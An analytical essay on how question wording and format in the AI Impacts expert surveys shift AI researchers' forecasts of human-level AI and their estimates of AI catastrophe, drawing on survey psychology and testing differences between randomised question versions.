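# How question wording changes AI researchers' estimates of catastrophe, and whether this shows unformed views

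## What the surveys asked, and what an unformed view would look like

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a recurring survey in which AI Impacts, a research group, asks published AI researchers when machines will match human workers and how likely advanced AI is to end in catastrophe. In the 2023 round, one group of respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and their pooled forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. A second group estimated the same for every *occupation*, and their pooled forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report both dates in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) and say they do not know what accounts for the gap. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation immediately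 or very soon after.

Many respondents may have had no date in mind until they read the question, and then based one on its wording. If so, they may have arrived at the ESPAI's headline result the same way, a median probability of 5% to 10% for human extinction or something comparably bad. But the largest shifts are in forecasts of when AI will match humans, while the median catastrophe estimate has stayed within that range across the wordings AI Impacts has tried.

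### Who answered

AI Impacts chooses respondents by publication record. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 round, for which the team wrote to authors from the previous year's NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. The 2022 round went to a random half of the authors at the same two conferences, because a different survey went to the other half. In 2023 the team added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and wrote to every author whose address it could find. Of the 20,066 addresses it found, 18,459 worked.

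| Round | Authors invited | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NIPS and ICML, 2015 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | Random half of NeurIPS and ICML, 2021 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Six venues, 2022 | 2,778 | 15% |

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* probably reports the results, since none of the earlier rounds had 1,580 respondents.

With a response rate of 15%, the sample could be skewed. To avoid attracting people with strong views on risk, Grace and colleagues described the topic in the 2023 invitation only as "the future of AI progress". They also offered everyone $50, after payment brought in more responses in a pilot. They then looked up public details of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000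 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee. The medians may therefore not represent the opinion of the field. This matters much less for the study of wording, which compares people who all chose to answer.

That comparison relies on random assignment. The survey software gave each respondent one randomly chosen version of a question, so the people who saw version A should resemble those who saw version B in seniority, optimism and everything else. If the two groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the version caused the difference. A version here includes the question's wording and any instructions and earlier questions that came with it. No respondent saw both versions, so a difference between the groups does not show that any individual gave contradictory answers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the team found in the early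 rounds that answers were sensitive to framing and has kept all the versions in use since.

### The timing questions

The 2047 forecast is for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). According to the questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

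The 2116 forecast is for full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that people could build machines to do any job better than human workers and at lower cost. The question includes the same jury exception and line about feasibility, but not the assumption of undisrupted science. Before answering it, respondents had estimated dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for that too. The two questions are nearly identical in meaning, but because their assumptions and the questions leading up to them differed, the 69-year gap can't be attributed to the change between "task" and "occupation" alone.

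All the timing questions also vary in a second, cleaner way. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents are given probabilities and estimate the years ("How many years until you expect" a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of HLMI). In the fixed-years format, they are given the years and estimate the probabilities ("How likely is it that HLMI exists" in 10, 20 and 40 years). For FAOL the last interval is 50 years; the 40 was a mistake in an earlier round that AI Impacts kept so that results could be compared. Respondents were randomly assigned to one format for the whole survey, half to each.

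A researcher who thinks there is an even chance of HLMI within 20 years would write 20 next to "50%" in the first format, and 50% next to "20 years" in the second, fixed-years format. Both answers mark the same point on a curve that shows the probability of HLMI rising over time. In their account of the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues called the two formats "logically equivalent", except that they ask about different points on that curve. They also found that respondents did not treat the formats as equivalent, and the fixed-years format has produced later forecasts in every round.

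The published dates come from fitted curves and are not medians of respondents' answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each set of three, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average curve crosses 50%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) notes that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. The data cleaning involved smaller ones. In 2023 the team entered "never" as 100,000,000 years and excluded answers from about 200 people who gave lower probabilities for later years, although the chance that an event has happened by a given year cannot fall as the year gets later. Some respondents therefore had trouble with the format, which is different from having no opinion.

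### The catastrophe questions

AI Impacts asks two kinds of question about catastrophe. Nearly all respondents get the overall-impact question, in which they are told to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and then asked how good or bad they think its long-run effect on humanity will be overall. They divide 100% among five outcomes, which run from "extremely good" through "on balance good", a roughly neutral option and "on balance bad" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The percentage they give the last outcome serves as a catastrophe estimate.

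The extinction-or-disempowerment question comes near the end of the survey, and respondents answer it with a single percentage. Its wording is "What probability do you put on" followed by a cause leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". There are three versions, and each respondent who gets the question sees one of them.

| Version | Cause named | Time limit | Answers, 2022 | Answers, 2023 |
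|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | none | 149 | 1,321 |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 162 | 661 |
| Hundred-year | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | – | 655 |

The first version covers any catastrophe caused by AI advances, at any time. The second covers only catastrophes through loss of control, and the third only those in the next century. A narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one that includes it, so a consistent set of respondents should give the second and third versions the same probability as the first or a lower one. A modest drop would show that people were reading carefully, while a rise would be harder to justify.

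Unlike the other three, the overall-impact question is conditional on HLMI, makes respondents weigh good outcomes alongside bad ones, and sets no fixed threshold for "extremely bad". None of the wordings isolates extinction or disempowerment. AI Impacts combined the two on purpose because it was interested in any scenario that amounts to the end of humanity, and it concedes that this leaves unclear how much of the answer refers to literal extinction. The ESPAI cannot show how much estimates would change if the two were separated.

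### Why a median can sit still

Unlike the timing dates, the catastrophe medians are ordinary medians, the middle answer when all the answers are ordered from lowest to highest. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. Suppose five researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The median is 5% and the mean is 13.6%. Five others see a new wording and answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 30% and 80%. Four of the five answers are different and the mean has risen to 23.2%, but the median is still 5%. Answers on either side of the median can move any distance without changing it, as long as they don't cross it.

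Round numbers make the median even harder to move. If many respondents answer 5, the median is probably 5, and many answers have to move past 5 before it changes. It may then jump straight to the next popular number.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the general version of the extinction-or-disempowerment question, because some respondents gave much higher answers. On the overall-impact question, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, but the median was 5% in both years. Since the median can stay the same while many answers change, a proper test of wording has to compare the whole distribution of answers.

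### Three predictions

A respondent has an unformed view, as used here, if they had no settled estimate before the question and made one up when asked. Survey researchers call this a "non-attitude". The hypothesis is that a large share of ESPAI respondents had unformed views, and that their sensitivity to wording shows this.

At first glance, it is reasonable to suspect that the surveys recorded unformed views. The 2022 questionnaire opens with a warning that many questions are very uncertain and a request for "current best guesses". The timing and catastrophe questions have boxes for numbers but none for "don't know". Respondents could skip nearly every question, but in 2023 an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it, so a number in the data is poor evidence that anyone held that number beforehand. AI Impacts also asks how much thought people have given to the timing of HLMI,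 on a five-step scale from "very little" to "a great deal". The fourth step, "a lot", is described as "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic". In 2016, 39% of respondents chose that step or the one above it, and 61% chose a lower one. Someone can have a rough estimate without having thought a lot, so 61% is a high upper limit on the share with unformed views about timing, and even that limit depends on people judging their own thinking correctly.

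If researchers' views are unformed, trivial changes of wording should move their answers a lot, because a person without a stored view has to rely on what is on the page, such as the dates offered, the examples, or the previous question. The switch between fixed years and fixed probabilities is the most trivial change, since it leaves the meaning alone. The step from HLMI to FAOL is less trivial, and the hundred-year limit is hardly trivial at all. Stable answers would not show that researchers have formed views, since people without a view could all give the same conventional small number under any wording.

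If views are unformed, the same person should also answer differently on another day, even if nothing relevant has happened in between. This is a more direct test because it doesn't depend on whether two questions mean the same thing. It requires asking the same people again after a few weeks, whereas the ESPAI asks each respondent its questions once per round and compares rounds as groups. The HLMI forecast moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, but those samples drew on different sets of authors, and ChatGPT came out in the meantime, so we can't tell from that shift whether researchers changed their minds or improvised their answers.

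Finally, both effects should be weaker among people who have thought about the matter. To test this, we can compare the gap between wordings within each group. A wide gap among people who had barely considered the question and a narrow one among those who had would support the hypothesis. An equally wide gap in both groups would suggest that something in the wordings also confuses people with considered views. Higher catastrophe estimates among those who have thought most would not be evidence either way, and worry may be what got them thinking. Seniority is a doubtful measure of thought in this test, since a researcher can work on computer vision for twenty years without estimating the odds of human extinction.

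## What psychology says about answers that change with wording

The suspicion that changeable answers come from people who have no real opinion goes back to Philip Converse, an American political scientist. In 1964 he analysed a survey in which interviewers had asked the same people the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. If everyone without a fixed opinion was guessing, these figures imply that only about 30% of the public had one.

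Converse argued that these people weren't simply changing their minds. If they had been, their 1958 answers should have predicted their 1960 answers better than their 1956 answers did, because opinions that drift should drift further in four years than in two. The 1956 and 1958 answers predicted the 1960 answers about equally well. Converse concluded that the public consisted of a hard core with fixed opinions and a remainder who answered at random. This model almost perfectly fitted one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electric power. It fitted the others less well, and Converse allowed for a small third group who had changed their minds. The question about government and business was abstract and far from most people's experience, and Converse thought many respondents had never considered it before the interview. A computer vision researcher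 asked to estimate when every occupation will be automated may be in much the same position.

### Settled opinions can look random too

In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) attributed inconsistent answers to vague questions and answer categories rather than unstable positions. Someone mildly in favour of a policy may answer for it one day and against it another, depending on how they read the question. Achen estimated how much noise this vagueness produces, applied the estimate to the earlier panel results, and found that it accounted for nearly all the inconsistency.

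Converse's and Achen's explanations are hard to tell apart by counting changed answers. Suppose 23% of people switch when they get the same yes-or-no question twice. Perhaps 46% choose yes or no with equal probability each time, and the other 54% never change. Or perhaps each person leans toward one answer and gives it 87% of the time, which also makes 23% switch (2 × 0.87 × 0.13). A third interview wouldn't help, because in both cases about 65% of people would give the same answer all three times.

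*Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) reports the 23% figure as the average across 53 surveys that gave respondents the same two-way choice twice within a few minutes, with other questions in between. Nothing relevant could have happened in that time, and people don't seem to notice the repetition. In an earlier study with this design, none of the 9,472 respondents mentioned it.

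Jenke and King think neither Converse's explanation nor Achen's accounts for most of the switching. They rewrote four questions from a 2008 election survey to meet current standards, and people switched about as often as before. In other experiments, they told respondents what to believe. One group read that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, and Candidate B had a one in four chance, and then voted for four offices. Anyone who wanted the better candidate should have chosen A all four times, but 45% didn't. Across eight surveys of this type, about half the respondents departed from the best choice. Jenke and King conclude that human choice is partly random even when people know what they prefer.

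I'm not sure the voting experiments support that strong a conclusion, since splitting four votes between two unknown candidates could be a deliberate hedge. But the minutes-apart result complicates one test of unformed views, asking AI researchers the same question again a few weeks later, because some of them would change their answers even if they all had settled views. To interpret the changes, we would need to know how much people with settled views vary when they estimate small probabilities, and we can't get that from a figure for two-way policy choices.

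### Reasons without a total

During the Cold War, 37% of Americans in one half of a survey sample were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. The other half were first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, which most of them favoured, and 73% of them then agreed to let the communist reporters in. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, use this experiment to argue that most people have a stock of often conflicting "considerations", meaning reasons to favour one side or the other, rather than a fixed opinion or no opinion at all. They answer a question by averaging whichever considerations are in mind at that moment. Recent thoughts, including those prompted by an earlier question, are more likely to be among them.

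One of Zaller and Feldman's respondents, a teacher, emphatically wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. A month later, the same teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. To see how common such conflicts were, Zaller and Feldman had interviewers ask people what had gone through their minds as they answered. On three policy issues, between 36% and 48% showed some sign of conflicting views. When interviewers asked for people's thoughts before taking an answer, about 75% did.

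An AI researcher could easily be in this state. They might know that models have improved quickly, that a system failed at something simple last week, and that several colleagues they respect are worried, without ever having turned any of this into a percentage. Their view is unformed, but their answer is still informative because it draws on some of these reasons. Averaging a thousand such answers would partly reflect people's reasons, whereas averaging a thousand made-up numbers would reflect only the questionnaire. Even so, the questionnaire will have affected which reasons people considered.

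Zaller and Feldman's account also implies that people who think about an issue more should give steadier answers, since they have more considerations to average. They found that politically aware people had more to say. On government services, the least aware group made 2.3 relevant remarks on average and the most aware made 4.7.

Their account explains the effects of wording better than it explains why people change their answers when asked the same question again. Jenke and King put the same priming question before an item both times they asked it. On that account, the prime should have brought the same considerations to mind each time and made answers more stable. The primes did affect people's answers, but people switched between the two times about as often as they did without primes.

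### Biases in people who know the subject

A respondent may also have a good view and report it badly. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a degree of "support", roughly how strong the case for it feels, and its judged probability is its support divided by the combined support for it and its alternative. If "death in an accident" has a support of 1 and the alternative has 9, the answer is 10%. If the question instead lists traffic accidents, drowning, electrocution and any other accident, people think of cases they had overlooked, support rises to perhaps 1.5, and the answer becomes 1.5 out of 10.5, or 14%. Breaking up the alternative lowers the answer in the same way.

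The best-known demonstration with experts is *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), which gave people a diagram of possible reasons a car won't start, such as a dead battery or a faulty ignition system, with a final branch for all other causes. Some people saw a version with several branches removed. The probability of the removed causes should all have gone to "all other causes", but only part of it did, and people spread the rest over the remaining branches.

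Car mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience made the same mistake. Tversky and Koehler recount that the mechanics gave a 22% chance that the cause was something other than the battery, the fuel system or the engine. When the diagram listed those other causes separately, the mechanics' total estimate for them rose to 44%, though they certainly already knew about causes such as a faulty starter motor. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested several explanations and attributed most of the effect to memory, because people find it harder to think of causes that aren't listed. Ambiguity about which causes belonged on which branch added to the effect.

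Memory can't fully explain the effect, though. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen asked people to estimate the chance that a business school other than Wharton would top the next *Business Week* ranking. Estimates rose when each school had its own line, but not when the schools were named together on one line as "Chicago or Harvard or Kellogg or Stanford or another school". In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), they suggest that people start by dividing the probability equally among the listed options, then adjust too little for what they know. They call the result partition dependence, because the answer depends on how the question divides up the possibilities.

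A question can suggest a way to divide the possibilities without listing them. *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) describes an experiment in which Chicago undergraduates estimated the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the following week. The median answer was 30%. When students were asked instead for the probability that the week's highest temperature would fall on a Sunday, the median was 15%. The first wording suggests two possibilities (Sunday is hottest or it isn't), and the second suggests seven.

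Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, treat such answers as a weighted mix of real belief and an equal split. In its simplest form:

judged probability = (1 − *w*) × belief + *w* × equal share

Here *w* is the weight on the equal split. We can estimate it roughly from an experiment described by Fox, Bardolet and Lieb. Fox and Clemen asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study probability judgments professionally, how many members the society would have in five years. For half of them, "more than 1,000" was one of five ranges, so its equal share was 20%. For the other half, four of the five ranges were above 1,000, so the equal share was 80%. The median probability of having more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second. Both numbers fit the formula if the underlying belief was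 about 9% and *w* was 25%.

Suppose an AI researcher privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and has the same *w* as the decision analysts.

| How the question divides the outcomes | Equal share for catastrophe | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Five outcomes, one of them catastrophic | 20% | 6.5% |
| Six outcomes, two of them catastrophic | 33% | 9.8% |
| Catastrophe or no catastrophe | 50% | 14% |

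The belief is 2% throughout. In the 2023 ESPAI, the mean was indeed lower on the overall-impact question, which had five outcomes, than on the general extinction-or-disempowerment question, which asked for one percentage. But a pull (*w*) of 25% is too strong for many of those respondents. It would make 12.5% the lowest possible answer to the yes-or-no form, and at least half of them answered 5% or lower. If the respondents who gave those low answers were thinking in terms of two outcomes, their *w* was at most 10%.

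Knowledge of the subject weakens the pull toward an equal split. In another of Fox and Clemen's studies, business students judged where two stock indexes would close at the end of the year. Their median rating of their own knowledge was 0 out of 10 for the Jakarta index and 7 for the NASDAQ. For some students, a close at 4,000 or below was one of four ranges; for others, it was divided into three of the four. The median probabilities for that outcome were 25% and 75% for Jakarta, exactly the equal split, and 25% and 50% for the NASDAQ. The implied *w* is 100% for Jakarta and 50% for the NASDAQ.

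That partly supports reading a large wording effect as a sign of ignorance, at least when the answers match the equal split. But the decision analysts were experts in probability and belonged to the society they were asked about, and their medians still differed by a factor of more than two.

McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, asked physicians to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery carries a risk of dying straight away but offers a better chance of living for five years. When the figures gave the percentage of patients alive at each stage, 16% of the physicians chose radiation, compared with 50% when the same results were given as the percentage dead. The physicians were given the probabilities and didn't have to estimate them, so the wording must have changed how they weighed the outcomes. This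 is weaker evidence about forecasts than the mechanics' answers are, but the physicians almost certainly had views about whether patients should live, which suggests that wording can change people's answers even when they have views on the subject.

### Do firm opinions resist rewording?

Survey researchers had long assumed that question wording sways people more when their opinions are weak. If they're right, a large wording effect suggests that few people hold firm opinions, which makes the argument from ESPAI answers to unformed views much stronger. Krosnick and Schuman (1988), in *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, tested the assumption in 27 experiments, all in national telephone surveys of American adults between 1974 and 1984. Each half of a sample got a different version of a question. Everyone then said how strongly they felt, how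 important the issue was to them, or how certain they were.

The experiments allowed 31 comparisons between people with firmer and weaker opinions. Firmer opinions shifted less with wording in 15 of them and more in 16. When Krosnick and Schuman pooled the experiments, they found no overall difference. However, in all three experiments that tested adding a middle option, such as "about the same as they are now", people with weaker feelings were more likely to choose it.

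Krosnick and Schuman could easily have reached the opposite conclusion from their first abortion experiment. Fewer people supported legal abortion for a married woman who wanted no more children if they had just been asked about a serious defect in the baby. In August 1979 this order effect was 10 percentage points among people who were very certain of their opinions and 28 points among those who found the issue difficult. In three repetitions, the effects for the same two groups were 15 and 18 points, 8 and 12, and 25 and 22. Krosnick and Schuman attributed the large gap in the first experiment to chance.

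Most of these questions were about policy, where there is no fact to get right. One, closer to a forecast, asked whether American oil would run out in about 15 years or still be plentiful in 25, and people tended to choose whichever answer they heard second. The order moved answers by 9 percentage points among those who felt very certain and by 18 among the rest, and a repeat of the experiment found shifts of 6 and 13 points. Measured by odds, though, the first experiment's effect was about as strong in both groups. Hearing the "run out" answer second multiplied the odds of choosing it by about 2.4 in the certain group and 2.2 in the other. The certain group moved fewer points because fewer of them chose that answer to begin with, 8% when they heard it first against 29% of the others. Similarly, a group with a median catastrophe estimate of 2% has less room to move down than one with a median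 of 20%, so a smaller shift in percentage points needn't mean that its members have thought harder.

The study's single questions about certainty or importance are a crude measure of how firm an opinion is. Lavine, Huff and colleagues (1998), in *The Moderating Influence of Attitude Strength on the Susceptibility to Context Effects*, used several measures three weeks before the experiment and found that weaker attitudes moved more with context. Attitude strength may therefore matter after all, when researchers measure it well. The ESPAI's question about prior thought is also a single item, and it doesn't measure conviction. Prior thought may be the better thing to ask about, since knowledge reduced partition dependence among the business students, but one self-rating is unlikely to separate real views cleanly from improvised ones.

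### Naming the year or naming the probability

The ESPAI's two timing formats closely resemble two methods in decision analysis, where an analyst fixes either a value or a probability and asks the expert for the other. When the true value is known, researchers can check which method does better.

*A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) found that people were slightly but consistently more accurate when given a value and asked for a probability than when given a probability and asked for a value. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) found a much bigger difference in overconfidence. People who had to produce a range that they were, say, 90% sure contained the answer made their ranges far too narrow. When other people were given a range and estimated the probability that it contained the answer, most of the overconfidence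 vanished. Both groups used the same kind of knowledge about the same quantities, so the difference came from the task.

On this evidence, the fixed-years format is the safer of the two. But ranges that are too narrow put the 10% year too late and the 90% year too early. They don't by themselves move the 50% year, so they don't explain why one format would give later dates at every probability.

Partition dependence doesn't explain the direction of the ESPAI gap either. The years 10, 20 and 40 divide the future into four periods, and a respondent with no idea when HLMI will arrive might spread the probability equally over them, answering 25%, 50% and 75%. Those answers put a 50% chance of HLMI at 20 years, sooner than the pooled forecasts in the surveys. A drift towards the equal split should therefore make fixed-years forecasts earlier, but they are later.

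Earlier answers can also affect later ones. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, examined probabilities that experts give online or in a workbook, without an interviewer. In their model, an expert's answer mixes the underlying probability with an equal split across the options and with the expert's most recent answers. The ESPAI asks for three answers per milestone and asks about the timing of several occupations' automation before it asks about FAOL, so earlier answers could influence many of the later ones.

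### What a gap between wordings can establish

Each explanation implies a different way to shrink the gap, and this is the best prospect for telling them apart.

| Explanation | What the respondent has beforehand | What should shrink the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitudes | Nothing relevant | Leaving out people who haven't thought about it |
| Vague questions | A settled view | Tighter definitions |
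| Considerations | Reasons, but no total | The same preceding questions, or more time to think |
| Judgment biases | A view, which the format distorts | Knowledge of the subject, though only in part |

A gap alone is consistent with every row of the table, and it doesn't show how many people are affected. If the means for two versions differ by 10 percentage points, the wording may have shifted every answer by 10 points, or a fifth of them by 50 and the rest not at all. Unformed views would be a much bigger problem for anyone using the survey if the whole sample had them than if only a fifth did. Comparing the full distributions narrows this down a little, and a cluster of answers exactly at the equal split would be suspicious, but nobody can identify the individuals who would have answered differently under the other wording.

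We can say more about the error in these estimates than about what caused it. When two logically equivalent questions get different answers, at least one answer is wrong by at least half the gap. If one format gives 20 years and its equivalent gives 40, at least one of them is off by ten years or more, whether respondents were guessing, misreading the question or drifting towards an equal split.

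## Randomised wordings of the catastrophe question

No two of the ESPAI's catastrophe questions are logically equivalent. Grace and colleagues explain that they name different causes and time limits because AI Impacts wanted to learn which scenarios worry researchers, as well as how much wording matters. A gap between the answers to two versions may therefore reflect a real difference in what people expect. But some gaps would be logically inconsistent, and a few of the published results seem to be of this kind.

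| Question | Round | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impact, "extremely bad" | 2016 | – | 5% | 9% | – |
| Overall impact, "extremely bad" | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| Overall impact, "extremely bad" | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | – |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | – |
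| Loss of control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Hundred-year | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Dashes mark figures missing from AI Impacts' reports on the 2022 and 2023 rounds. All eight medians are 5% or 10%, while the means range from 9% to 20.5%.

Grace and colleagues describe the people in the last column both as giving "at least a 10% chance" and as giving a "greater than 10% chance". IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* repeated the second phrase and also described the medians as means. The first phrase must be the right one, because if 51% of the loss-of-control group had answered above 10%, the median would have been above 10% rather than exactly 10%. The distinction matters because many people probably answered exactly 10%, since it is a round number.

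### Loss of control against any route to catastrophe

Catastrophe through loss of control is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI advances, so it can't be more probable than the general category. Yet in both 2022 and 2023, the median estimate for the loss-of-control version was double that for the general version. After the 2022 round, AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be noise, since different people answered the two versions, or might come from the representativeness heuristic. This is people's habit of judging an event by how well it fits a familiar picture, which can make a specific story seem likelier than a vague one that includes it.

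Grace and colleagues publish no significance tests for the gaps between versions, so the tests here are new arithmetic on their published figures. The usual test for two shares is:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares answering at least 10%, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and p is the share in both groups combined. The denominator is the size of gap that chance typically produces. When there is no real difference, z is above 2 or below −2 less than one time in twenty.

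The gap between the loss-of-control version and the general version is 0.51 − 0.47 = 0.04, and the typical chance gap is 0.024, so z is about 1.7. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eleven. The preprint's more exact figure of 51.4% raises z to about 1.8, but noise is still a reasonable explanation on this test.

Chance is a less reasonable explanation for the difference in means. In 2023 the mean for the loss-of-control wording was 3.2 percentage points higher than for the general one. The published standard deviations imply that chance would typically produce a gap of 1.2 points, so z is about 2.7. In 2022 the gap was 4.8 points, but z was only about 1.8 because the groups were small. Combining the two rounds, with more weight on the larger one, gives a gap of about 3.5 points and a z of 3.2. Chance would produce a gap that large about once in 600 tries. The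 loss-of-control wording therefore probably raises people's answers, mostly at the high end. The middle half of the answers to the general version spans 19 points, which would fit a range from 1% to 20%. For loss of control it spans 29 points, which would fit 1% to 30%. Each span was the same in 2022 and 2023.

Naming loss of control may remind people, even those with a considered view, of a way things could go wrong that "future AI advances" doesn't bring to mind. The longer diagram similarly reminded the car mechanics of faults they already knew about.

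The question is also ambiguous. It asks for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing human extinction" or something similar. A hurried reader might assume that humans have lost control and estimate only how likely extinction would then be. That reader could coherently give a higher answer than to the general question. Neither the 2022 report nor the journal article mentions this reading. It could be tested by asking separately how likely humans are to lose control and how likely catastrophe would be if they did.

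### The hundred-year limit

Adding "within the next 100 years" to the general version should logically lower the answers or leave them unchanged, and it lowered them. The share answering at least 10% fell from 47% to 41% (z of about 2.5), and the mean fell from 16.2% to 14.4%, though the evidence for that drop is weaker (z of 1.7). The fall in the share is in the expected direction and fairly hard to attribute to chance, so at least some respondents probably took the time limit into account rather than giving the same stock number to any alarming question about AI.

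The size of the drop is also plausible. The two means imply that respondents placed about nine tenths of the risk within the next century, which fits the HLMI forecast of 2047 better than the FAOL forecast of 2116. If catastrophe required machines that could do every occupation, respondents should have placed far more of the risk after the next century.

The widest gap between randomly assigned catastrophe questions is between the hundred-year version, where 41% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and the loss-of-control version, where 51% did (z ≈ 3.6). Either figure could logically be the higher one, since the first question restricts the date and the second restricts the cause. But a journalist reporting how many AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe could honestly use either figure, and so report either a minority or a majority.

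### A ten-point change that left the median alone

On the overall-impact question in 2023, 58% of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. The median therefore falls among the 20% who answered at least 5% but less than 10%, most of whom probably wrote 5%. It would drop below 5% only if about 8% of all respondents moved from 5% or more to a lower answer, and it would reach 10% only if another 12% moved up to 10% or more.

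AI Impacts considers whether unworried people might have abandoned the survey. Even under its most pessimistic assumptions about who dropped out or skipped the questions, the true medians would be the answers now at the 47.5th and 45th percentiles, which are also 5%.

In 2022, 48% of respondents to the overall-impact question answered 10% or more, so another 2% doing so would have doubled the median. By 2023 the share had fallen to 38%, a drop far too large for chance (z is about 4.4), yet the median stayed at 5% despite this real fall in pessimistic answers. The share answering 10% or more was only four points higher for the loss-of-control version than for the general version, but the median doubled because those four points took the share past half. The doubling makes loss of control look like a much greater worry than the means suggest.

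The answers behind these medians vary widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave the ESPAI's general version to 241 language models and analysed the 1,321 researchers' answers for comparison. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%, so at least one researcher in twenty answered 70% or higher. Those answers account for at least 3.5 points of the 16.2% mean. In the 2022 overall-impact question, a quarter of respondents gave the worst outcome a 0% chance.

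### The same researchers, asked twice

In 2023 the mean answer to the overall-impact question was 9%, lower than for any of the other three versions. The mean for the general version was 16.2%. Nearly everyone answered the overall-impact question first and one of the other three near the end of the survey, so this comparison was not randomised, and the gap includes any effect of the questions in between.

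It also runs in an unexpected direction. Only the overall-impact question is conditional on HLMI existing, and if AI is mainly dangerous at that level, removing the condition should lower the estimate. The chance that weaker AI causes a catastrophe before HLMI exists could raise the estimate instead, but that chance would have to be very high. Suppose respondents put the chance of HLMI at 80% and the chance of catastrophe given HLMI at 9%. To reach 16.2% overall, they would need to believe that AI causes a catastrophe in 45% of the futures where HLMI never arrives.

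Partition dependence, the drift towards an equal split, correctly predicts higher estimates with two outcomes than with five, because the equal share rises from 20% to 50%. Putting the two 2023 means into the formula from the previous section gives an underlying belief of about 5.5% and a weight of 24% on the equal split, close to the 25% for the decision analysts.

The match looks much less impressive next to the 2022 means of 14% and 15.7%, a gap of under 2 points. For that year, the same formula gives a weight of 6% on the equal split and an underlying estimate of about 14%. For the formula to explain both years, researchers would have had to become four times as susceptible to the equal split in a little over a year, while their underlying estimate fell by more than half. Sampling error may have hidden some of the gap in 2022, when only 149 people answered the general version, but probably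 not all of it. Partition dependence may contribute to the 2023 gap, but it can't explain why the gap grew.

The gap grew almost entirely because the mean on the overall-impact question fell by 5 points, while the mean on the general version rose by half a point. If researchers had become less worried between the two rounds, both means should have fallen. The 2023 sample drew on more venues, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the two original conferences had similar opinions to the rest. Their published comparison covers only forecasts of timing, however.

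A change in the questionnaire is another possible explanation. According to AI Impacts, half the respondents in 2023 rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they reached the overall-impact question. The questions about such risks were new that year. They covered eleven harms, most of them well short of extinction, and may have led people to put more of their 100% on "on balance bad" and less on "extremely bad". Respondents were randomly assigned to see these questions, so comparing those who did with those who didn't would show whether the questions had this effect. Grace and colleagues do not report that comparison.

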